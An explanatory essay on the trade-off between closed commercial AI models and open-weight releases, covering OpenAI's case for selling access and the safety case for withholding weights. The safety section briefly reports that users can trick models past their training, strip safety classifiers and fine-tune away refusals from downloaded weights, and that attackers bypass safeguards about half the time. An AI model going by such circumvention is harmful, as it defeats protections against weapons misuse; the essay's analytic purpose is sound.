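# Closed commercial AI models, broad access, and the trade-off between openness and control

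## What open, closed and broad access mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how other people can use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on computers they control and offer access through apps and paid services. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish their models as files that anyone can download. The dispute over which approach is better is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each side claims its approach spreads the benefits more widely and more safely.

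The question is whether selling access to closed models can bring the benefits of AI to as many people as possible, and more safely than publishing the models would. Most of the parties profit from the view they hold, so a second question is which of their claims are consistent with independent evidence.

### Weights, and what holding them allows

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model can predict text and then produce it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials. Much of what a model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them, the code to run them and enough hardware has a working model.

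The developer of a closed model does not give out copies of it. Outsiders use the model through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. In both cases, the customer's text goes to the provider, whose computers run the model and send back an answer.

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, which an API customer cannot do. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found a member who used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words on local hardware. Someone with the weights can also inspect the model's internal workings, while an API customer sees only its inputs and outputs. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further to change what it does) however they like.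 Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but they choose the methods and keep the altered model on their servers.

The holder of a downloaded model can also keep it forever, while a closed model is available only as long as its developer offers it. Anthropic, for example, promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.2, its flagship of November 2026, before 9 November 2027. A downloaded copy also doesn't change without warning, whereas one member of the forum complained that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows.

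Each of these freedoms reduces the provider's control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones: more people can obtain them, users can customise them further, users can run and adapt them on local hardware, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate their use. With a closed model, the provider can watch for suspicious requests, limit how many requests a customer sends, close an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It can also choose to publish the weights later. After that, it can offer a better version, but it cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

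Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, which determines who may have a part of a system, from access, which also depends on resources, usability and utility. Kimi K3, Moonshot's leading model, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. On the forum, whether running a model at home saved money depended on the job. One member estimated that processing eight billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to be cheaper than OpenAI.

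### The steps between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six steps along it, based on releases from 2018 to 2022, and current models still fit the scale well enough. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, whose business depends on hosting open models. The examples below come from the model tables of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress; *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026), a technology blog's round-up of vendors' announcements; and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who has helped build open models.

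| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or a paper | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician (unreleased as of May 2026) |
| Gradual or staged | More access at each of several dates | Moonshot's Kimi K3: a subscription service first, then the weights |
| Hosted | A website or app to type into | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on claude.ai |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the customer's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
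| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2 |

A model can be on two steps of the scale at once, as Fable 5.2 is, because Anthropic also sells access to it through an API. Staged release fits the scale poorly because it concerns when people get access rather than how much they get. Solaiman's example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms.

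At the hosted, API and downloadable steps, the developer also decides whether to give everyone access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification and to certain enterprise customers. This trusted-access programme is a form of structured access. Under structured access, people use a model on conditions that the developer sets and can change.

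Access restrictions of this kind work poorly for downloadable models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, but they were leaked within about a week. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer released a hosted version. According to Solaiman, each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but makes risks harder to control. She adds that closed release leaves power with the few organisations rich enough to build such systems.

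### Open weights and open source

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models by the most widely cited standard, though people often call them "open source". The difference between the two terms matters.

The standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms in practice, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data (which the definition calls "data information") for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

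Under that last requirement, a developer does not have to release data that it cannot share, as long as it describes where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. Lambert uses a stricter test, under which an open-source release must include the training data.

Releasing only a model's weights is like releasing a finished program without its source code. People can run the model, and capable users can alter it, but outsiders cannot see what went into it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious for that reason: "We might not know what's in there." Many users do not mind. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA insisted that a model nobody can rebuild is not open source, while others replied that hardly anyone could afford to rebuild one and the weights are the useful part.

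Hardly any well-known developer meets the full standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, so the finding is more believable because it runs against Mozilla's interest. Meeting the standard is technically possible. Ai2 published the data and code behind Olmo 3, and a Swiss public consortium did the same for a national model that it trained on public supercomputers.

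Whether a model counts as open source depends partly on its licence. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them almost without conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once revenue exceeds $20 million, and Lambert does not count such custom terms as open source. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI.

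### Four things that "democratising AI" can mean

Companies of every kind promise to "democratise" AI or to give everyone access to it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that the phrase covers four goals. One of the five co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which sells closed models, but the distinctions favour neither open nor closed models.

- **Use:** more people can use AI, because it is cheap, simple and available where they live.
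- **Development:** more people can take part in designing, building and adapting it. BLOOM, a language model that over a thousand volunteers built to work in 46 languages, is an example.
- **Profits:** the money that AI earns for the firms controlling it reaches more people. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself to donate a share of its profits if they ever exceeded something like 1% of the world's economic output.
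- **Governance:** more people have influence over how AI is used, developed and shared, through legislation, for instance, or through citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written that the benefits of advanced AI, access to it and its governance should all be widely and fairly shared. A company can share one of these without sharing the others.

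A tenant with little schooling can use a free chatbot to write a clear, formal complaint to her landlord that she could not have written alone. Millions of others can do the same, so the chatbot scores very high on use. However, she cannot examine the model or train it to write better in her own language. The company keeps whatever it earns, and her conversations may help it improve the product. She has no vote on what the chatbot refuses to discuss, when it changes or when the free version ends.

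Publishing the weights would help with development, at least for people with the skill and hardware, but it would do less for the other two. One company would also be making an irreversible decision for everybody. Seger and colleagues note that Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended open release as a way to keep AI out of the hands of "a centralised, unelected entity" but did not address who should make such an important decision.

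The goals can also conflict. If the public, properly consulted, wanted tighter limits on a dangerous system, democratic governance would mean less use and less development. People can also sometimes share in a system's benefits without using it themselves. For example, few people besides pharmaceutical researchers have much use for AI that discovers drugs, and it could also be used to find toxins. A small number of licensed users could run it, and everyone could have the medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that a speaker who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" and not refer to democracy. A claim about broad access is hard to test until its author says whether it concerns use, development, profits or governance.

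### Where the leading models stand

The term "closed" fits individual models better than whole companies, because some companies release both closed and open-weight models. The newest flagships are closed. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google added three models to its Gemini 4 family. Nobody outside those companies can download any of them. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is also closed, but Alibaba has published the weights of many other Qwen models. OpenAI and Google also have open-weight families, gpt-oss and Gemma.

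Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are among the strongest open-weight models. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and open models held the next four. According to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. The gap was wider for models that run on smaller hardware. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below.

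Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the earlier leading model's, the lag was six months.

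Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months from different data. It used the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In its fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models manage tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models do. Mozilla also estimates that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would narrow the gap. Epoch's estimate of the lag instead grew, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026.

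The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Its data were imperfect, and outside hosts that run open models badly may have inflated the result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The general estimates all predate the November flagship models, and because open developers catch up in jumps, the gap on any one day can be far from the average.

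## The case for closed products as the way to reach everyone

OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed and argues that everyone will benefit from AI through its products. When it launched in 2015, it had nothing to sell and planned to share its research freely. Its leaders later argued that frontier models cost so much that only a business can pay for them, and that the same business can offer them free or cheaply to people who could never run one themselves. OpenAI earns its money from subscriptions, API fees and advertising, so it profits when people accept this argument.

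### From sharing research to selling access

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders thought that freedom from financial obligations would help them put the public good first. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

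The founders did not promise to publish everything, and they did not say what they would do if they built a very powerful system. Elon Musk, then co-chair with Sam Altman, came closer to promising people the technology itself. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

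Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, gave "open" a narrower meaning. Somebody had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world more dangerous, and had pointed him to a blog post on the subject. The post described the danger of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. If a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded in a reply on 2 January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

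OpenAI (2024) published this exchange when Musk sued it, to show that Musk had understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing its most advanced systems, and the email does show that. However, Sutskever's reason for closing was safety, and he added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. He did not mention products or revenue, or explain how the benefits would reach everyone.

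OpenAI made the narrower meaning public in its 2018 Charter. It stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. It also expected to need "substantial resources", but did not explain in the Charter where the money would come from.

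The answer came in June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) launched its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3 and related models. It gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing the models:

- Sales would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have benefited from them. An API would bring them within reach of smaller businesses and organisations.
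- OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

These reasons do not all support closed weights equally. Large models are hard to run, which is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have sold access to small businesses while letting a university with its own computers download the model. The risk of misuse is a direct reason to withhold weights, but it concerns safety, not how many people benefit. The argument that closed weights broaden access therefore depends mainly on revenue, and on whether OpenAI would lose that revenue if it published the weights.

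At first, OpenAI ran the API as a private test, reviewed each product built on it before it could go live, and admitted very few academic researchers out of tens of thousands of applicants. It planned to broaden access over time. Three months after the launch, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for a licence if anyone could download the model.

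### How mass use became the aim

At this stage OpenAI was selling mainly to software developers. After it released ChatGPT to the public in 2022, its leaders increasingly emphasised people using AI directly. Altman put this most clearly in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he wrote that "more usage of AI in the world will lead to good". He wanted to encourage use through the API and open-source releases, and he expected wider access to bring better research, more benefits and more decentralised power.

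OpenAI changed its view of where AI's benefits would come from. When the company launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, Altman recalled in *GPT-4o* that the founders had expected to create AI and use it themselves to benefit the world. He wrote that it now looked as if other people would use it to create things that benefit everyone. A year later, in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that many people around the company in its early days had thought that only a few trusted people should have AI, which they imagined as something like an oracle that would advise scientists and presidents. That recollection is hard to reconcile with the public announcement of 2015, in which OpenAI hoped that AI would be broadly and evenly distributed.

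OpenAI's estimate of the money it needed grew too. In its 2024 reply to Musk, OpenAI said its leaders had realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In his 2025 letter, Altman put the requirement at hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions. By then OpenAI needed money to serve users as well as to do research. Altman wrote that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and had to limit their use and run its systems slowly.

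This makes the argument stronger than it was in 2020. A published model helps nobody until somebody pays for the computers that run it. For billions of people to use a frontier model every day, someone has to build and operate an enormous number of data centres, whether or not the weights are public. OpenAI can say that it is doing this work and that a developer who only publishes weights is not.

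Altman planned to fund free access through a cross-subsidy, in which some customers cover the cost of serving others. He wrote in the GPT-4o post that OpenAI was a business and would find plenty to charge for, which would help it provide free service to, he hoped, billions of people. He was proud that the free version had no advertisements. In January 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it would test them in the free version and in its cheapest subscription. The first principle in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) is "mission alignment", which means that the company pursues advertising only to support its mission and make AI more accessible.

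OpenAI's executives defended advertising in ChatGPT as a way to reach people who cannot pay. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told an audience at Davos that OpenAI's mission was not only for the part of humanity "who can pay", and that the company needed a strong business model to reach the rest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). After Anthropic used the Super Bowl to mock advertising in chatbots, Altman replied in a post, reprinted in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, whereas OpenAI also had to reach billions who could not afford a subscription, because "access creates agency". OpenAI later credited advertising with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

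Two texts from 2026 contain the fullest version of the argument. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five principles:

- Under democratization, OpenAI will resist the concentration of power. Everyone should have access to AI, and democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it, so that AI companies do not settle them alone.
- Empowerment means giving users wide freedom to pursue their own goals, within limits that minimise harm.
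- Universal prosperity requires cheap and abundant computing. Altman offers this as the reason for buying huge amounts of it while OpenAI's revenue is still relatively small.
- Resilience means preparing society as a whole for the risks, for example with defences that work against any new pathogen.
- Adaptability leaves OpenAI free to change its positions. Altman can imagine periods when it would have to give up some empowerment in return for more resilience.

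Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned this into a plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They compare AI to electricity, which reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Its benefits spread unevenly at first, but ordinary life changed as more households got it. The comparison suits a company that sells access to AI, because those households could use electricity without owning a power station.

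### The argument in five premises

Put together from these texts, OpenAI's argument has one moral premise and four empirical ones:

1. Everyone should benefit from advanced AI. (Moral)
2. People benefit from AI mainly by using it. (Empirical)
3. Frontier models need an amount of capital that only revenue can supply. (Empirical)
4. Earning that revenue requires keeping the weights closed. (Empirical)
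5. The revenue pays for free or cheap use by people who could not otherwise afford it. (Empirical)

The conclusion is that OpenAI should keep the weights of its frontier models closed and sell access to them. Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the first premise, OpenAI's moral aim. The other four premises are about how people, markets and companies behave, so someone can share that aim completely and still reject the conclusion.

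OpenAI has explained the fourth premise least. The 2020 announcement has a sentence on how sales pay for research but nothing on why a company could not sell access to a model that it had also published. The missing step is about prices. Suppose that a company spends F on training a model. It has P paying customers, and each brings in m more than it costs to serve them. It also has N free users, and each costs c to serve and brings in a from advertising. The company covers its costs if

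P × m + N × a ≥ F + N × c

Now suppose the company publishes the weights. Another firm can download them, skip the training cost F, and sell access for slightly more than the cost of running the model. To keep its customers, the company has to lower its price to about the same level, and its margin m falls towards zero. On this reasoning, publishing today's model would leave too little money to train the next one or to keep offering free access.

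The same inequality shows how advertising can change the company's incentives. As long as a is smaller than c, each additional free user adds to the company's losses, so it has a reason to restrict the free service. Once a is larger than c, each free user brings in more than they cost, and the company has a reason to seek more. This is the best argument for advertising as a route to broad access, because the free service no longer depends on the company's generosity or the patience of its paying customers.

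However, the inequality is only about what a company can afford. A company with money left over could spend it on free users, on a larger model or on its investors. The fifth premise is therefore also a claim about what OpenAI will choose to do, and closed weights do not guarantee that choice.

### What closed products would have to achieve

Even if all five premises are true, they do not quite justify the conclusion. OpenAI defends closed products on the grounds that they benefit everyone. That defence works only if closed products actually bring about this benefit, no less harmful approach would do so as well, and the benefit outweighs the harm to everyone affected. For example, a new motorway through a village might shorten journeys, but that doesn't justify building it if widening the old road would shorten them as much with less harm, or if the village loses more than the drivers gain.

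The second and fifth premises are about whether closed products work, and the third and fourth are about whether they are necessary. None of the five is about what people lose when one company holds the weights, so the argument needs at least one more premise, that the gains outweigh that loss. This premise is partly empirical and partly moral.

The third premise is too strong as worded, because most of OpenAI's early capital came from investors. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. In return, Microsoft was to get a share of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment. OpenAI can reasonably reply that this money is an advance on revenue, since investors would not have provided it without expecting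 a return. A government could also pay. A Swiss public consortium produced a fully open national model, although that model was far from the frontier. The premise holds up better as a claim about what has paid for frontier models so far than as a claim about what could pay for them.

OpenAI's own statements weaken the fourth premise. Three weeks after its reply to Musk, OpenAI (2024) submitted comments on open weights to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. It repeated its revenue and misuse reasons from 2020, but noted that many companies release weights for business reasons, such as building their brand, recruiting staff and attracting developers who improve the technology. It concluded that open weights and API products were both tools for achieving beneficial AI, and that the best American AI industry would include both.

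Altman went further in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model. Asked about releasing weights, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025). A week later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he expected to give people more control over the technology, including through more open-sourcing, with some trade-off against safety.

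Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made a completely closed approach harder to justify. That lead matters because closed weights protect a company's margin only as long as its model is clearly better than the models people can download.

OpenAI has since published the gpt-oss models and kept its flagships closed. This practice fits a narrower version of the fourth premise, that a company needs to keep its best models closed while they are earning the money for the next ones. That version is much easier to defend, but it gives no reason to keep a model closed after the company has stopped selling it. OpenAI would then need to rely on the danger of misuse. A middle course is to publish the weights under a licence like Kimi K3's, with separate agreements for larger resellers. If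 other firms respect such terms, the developer can publish and still be paid. Whether it would be paid enough for frontier training is an empirical question.

Advertising has to meet the same three conditions separately. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its advertising plans, objected that advertising is not necessary. In an essay DT Next published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she called it "a false choice" to assume, as people often do, that a company must either reserve AI for those who can pay or accept advertising that exploits its users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, her alternatives include subsidies from business customers, independent bodies with real power over how companies use people's data, and cooperatives that manage the data.

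The first of these is close to what Altman himself had proposed in 2024. Advertising is necessary only if it helps to pay for free use and the money from subscribers and business customers can't cover the cost. OpenAI's January announcement described those two lines of business as "already strong", but they could be strong and still bring in less than a free service for the whole world would cost.

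The other objection is that advertising may harm users. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that advertisers become a second, more lucrative group of customers, so the developer turns from improving the tool for its users to shaping their behaviour for advertisers. OpenAI has promised that advertising will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it will never sell users' data to advertisers and that it does not try to maximise the time people spend in the app. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because a growing advertising business gives the company strong reasons to override them. Her prediction is based on incentives, not on evidence that OpenAI has broken a promise, but a likely harm still counts against the gain in access.

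### Benefit, use and power

The step from the first premise to the second is the easiest to miss because "AI benefits everyone" sounds like "everyone uses AI", though neither follows from the other.

Drug discovery is one case in which people can benefit from AI without using it, and so are some of OpenAI's best examples. In its reply to Musk, the company mentioned Lifespan, a healthcare provider in Rhode Island, which used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms from a college reading level to one suitable for an eleven-year-old. Patients who can now understand the forms benefit without using the model themselves. The comparison with electricity also involves indirect benefits. Altman and Pachocki credit electrification with helping to lengthen lives through better healthcare and sanitation, and people gained from these without operating the machines in hospitals or waterworks.

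People can also use AI and be worse off overall. A translator might lose most of her clients to a chatbot and still use it every day because her remaining clients expect it. Free access wouldn't make up for her lost income. Altman seems to accept this, since he writes in *Our principles* that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value that AI creates. The June plan also makes sharing the economic gains a separate goal from giving everyone a personal AGI, which would be unnecessary if use alone spread the benefits.

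So the argument depends heavily on the word "mainly" in the second premise. Wide use matters a great deal if the greatest benefits come from millions of people solving problems that only they know about, as Altman now believes. But if most of the benefits reach people through a small number of expert users, as new medicines do, OpenAI could no longer say that a mass-market product was the main way to benefit everyone, though it might still have reasons to keep its models closed.

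In 2026 Altman promised people power as well as the use of AI. In *Our principles* he contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". In the June plan he and Pachocki say they want many people, companies, communities and countries to be able to "build, benefit, and hold power", and they reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and gains.

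If the goal includes dispersing power, the five premises no longer support the conclusion, because they cover benefits, use and money but not who makes decisions. The fourth premise even counts against the conclusion. The developer's margin depends on other firms being unable to offer the same model, so the company funds wide use by keeping exclusive control of something very valuable. Someone who cares about both wide use and dispersed power has to ask how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

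OpenAI could reply in two ways. It could say that power can mean the ability to get things done, which is how Altman uses the idea when he writes that access creates agency. In this sense, a free chatbot gives power to the tenant who uses it to write to her landlord. But Altman's warning about a handful of companies is about who controls the technology, and the tenant has no influence over that. OpenAI could also say that democratic institutions will make the key decisions. This would address control, even with closed weights. But Altman does not name the decisions or the institutions, or explain whether a company would have to obey them.

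The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* identifies a different gap in the April text. Altman contrasts concentrated power with AI in the hands of users, but leaves out a third possibility, a varied field of competing providers. This omission is convenient for OpenAI, which can remain a central provider, or even grow, while presenting every new user as a step towards decentralisation.

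Competition would matter even if every provider were closed, because a user who dislikes one company's prices or rules could switch to another. OpenAI has acknowledged competition in other documents. Altman's 2025 letter refers to "a world of many great AGI companies", and the June plan includes companies and countries among those who should be able to build. But three or four closed providers would still be a small handful of companies, and a country that can only rent its AI from them is not building its own. Altman and Pachocki mention "open ecosystems" among the things that matter for a good future, but they do not say whether these would include a frontier model's weights.

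## The case for keeping dangerous models closed

Safety gives a developer a reason to keep a model closed that is unrelated to revenue or to how many people can use the model. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, its developer should not publish the weights, because the developer could never get them back or control what people did with them. The same argument applies to a charity or a government laboratory with nothing to sell.

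The safety argument for closed models can also conflict with broad access. OpenAI counts every additional user as a gain when it argues for a free chatbot, but each additional user of a model that can design a virus is also another person who might use it to do so. Closed weights alone do not solve this, since a company that sold the same capability to everyone through an API would also be helping attackers. Under the safety argument, companies should therefore keep weights closed and also limit what customers can do, and sometimes who can become a customer.

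### What a developer gives up with the weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a model released in an uncontrolled way is "entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He added that open source was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks.

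Developers do not find every danger before release, so it matters that they cannot reverse an open-weight release. If a developer discovers after a month that a closed model is dangerous, it can withdraw the model, and people will have had only that month to misuse it. With an open-weight model, misuse can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

A developer that releases a model for download also loses control of its safeguards. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons, but in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that people can trick any model into ignoring its training. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has therefore also run a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to such weapons. In some models it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of serving customers. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave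 out the classifier and train the model not to refuse.

Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model before release would be a better safeguard, but a little further training can often undo the current methods, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports. The Czech news article *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* (volny.centrum.cz) reports that OpenAI concedes in the documentation for its open-weight models that it cannot rely on central safeguards after release.

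The developer also loses the chance to catch an attack in preparation. It may notice that a series of innocent-looking questions to a model it hosts adds up to a plan, but it can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

Closed models are not secure either. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. These safeguards still have some value, because users can't remove them as they can with an open model, and the provider has a chance to notice each attempt to get past them.

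### Where attack is faster than defence

Losing control of a model is not necessarily harmful overall, because defenders can download it too and may outnumber attackers. The safety argument therefore also needs the premise that in some fields a capable model helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Governments would have to detect the outbreak and organise vaccines and treatment for enormous numbers of people while the virus spread by itself. An AI model might speed up vaccine design without making manufacturing and distribution much faster.

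He also argues that society has so far been protected because few people have both the ability and the motive to cause a pandemic. A person who can make a biological weapon is probably a highly trained scientist with a career to lose. A capable model could give the same ability to a disturbed person who lacks the training.

If n people are able to carry out an attack, and each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To use invented numbers, with a thousand specialists and a p of one in a million, that chance is about 0.1%. If a model gives the same ability to a million people and p stays the same, it rises to about 63%.

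Sceptics reply that search engines already provide the information. Amodei answers that search engines have never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how, and that a model can help someone fix mistakes as they work. Sceptics also argue that society can block attacks in other ways, such as by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Amodei supports mandatory screening, but points to an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

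Amodei thinks the best objection is that very few violent people may want to attempt a biological attack, because it takes months of patience, may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people. But he thinks this is too weak a protection to rely on, since one person with the motive would be enough.

Amodei is less worried about cyberattacks than biological attacks because they are less likely to kill people, and he sees some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest enough. The attacker's advantage over the defender therefore differs between fields, and even in biology it is a forecast. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question, but such tests can settle only part of it, because they can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population.

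### Bostrom on openness and the race

Amodei's example is about people who misuse a finished model, while Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is mainly about how openness would affect a race between developers to build superintelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was not selling a model, though he thanked the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for comments. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and ideas promptly. His argument applies to model weights only to the extent that releasing them helps rivals catch up.

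Bostrom thinks openness would plausibly speed up AI research, leaving less time to work out how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so further openness would help them less than it helped other AI researchers. He considers the effect on preparation time fairly weak, because a little more openness would change the overall pace only modestly. People who care mainly about those alive today might even welcome faster progress, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and superintelligence might greatly reduce that.

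He gives more weight to how close the race would be. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead at the end. That makes it harder for a team to be careful without falling behind. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test a control mechanism after the rest of its system works. In a close race, a less careful team may overtake it in that time. The team would also fall behind if it used a safety measure that made its system much worse, such as one that made it run a hundred times slower.

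Keeping models closed may not give a developer much time. If the best open-weight model is only about four months behind the leading developer, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a six-month pause could put that developer behind a model anyone can download. Its closed rivals may be even closer.

Openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom counts this in its favour, but he worries about a world with many independent powers. If engineering a destructive microbe became cheap while protection remained prohibitively expensive, he would expect somebody to release one eventually.

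A simple model in one of his footnotes shows how closed research can favour large organisations. It assumes that building an advanced AI requires k key ideas, and that a researcher finds each one at a rate of r per year. Over y years, someone working alone has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a given idea, and p^k of finding them all. For a group of n people working together, the probability for each idea is q = 1 − e^(−rny), so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to find them all.

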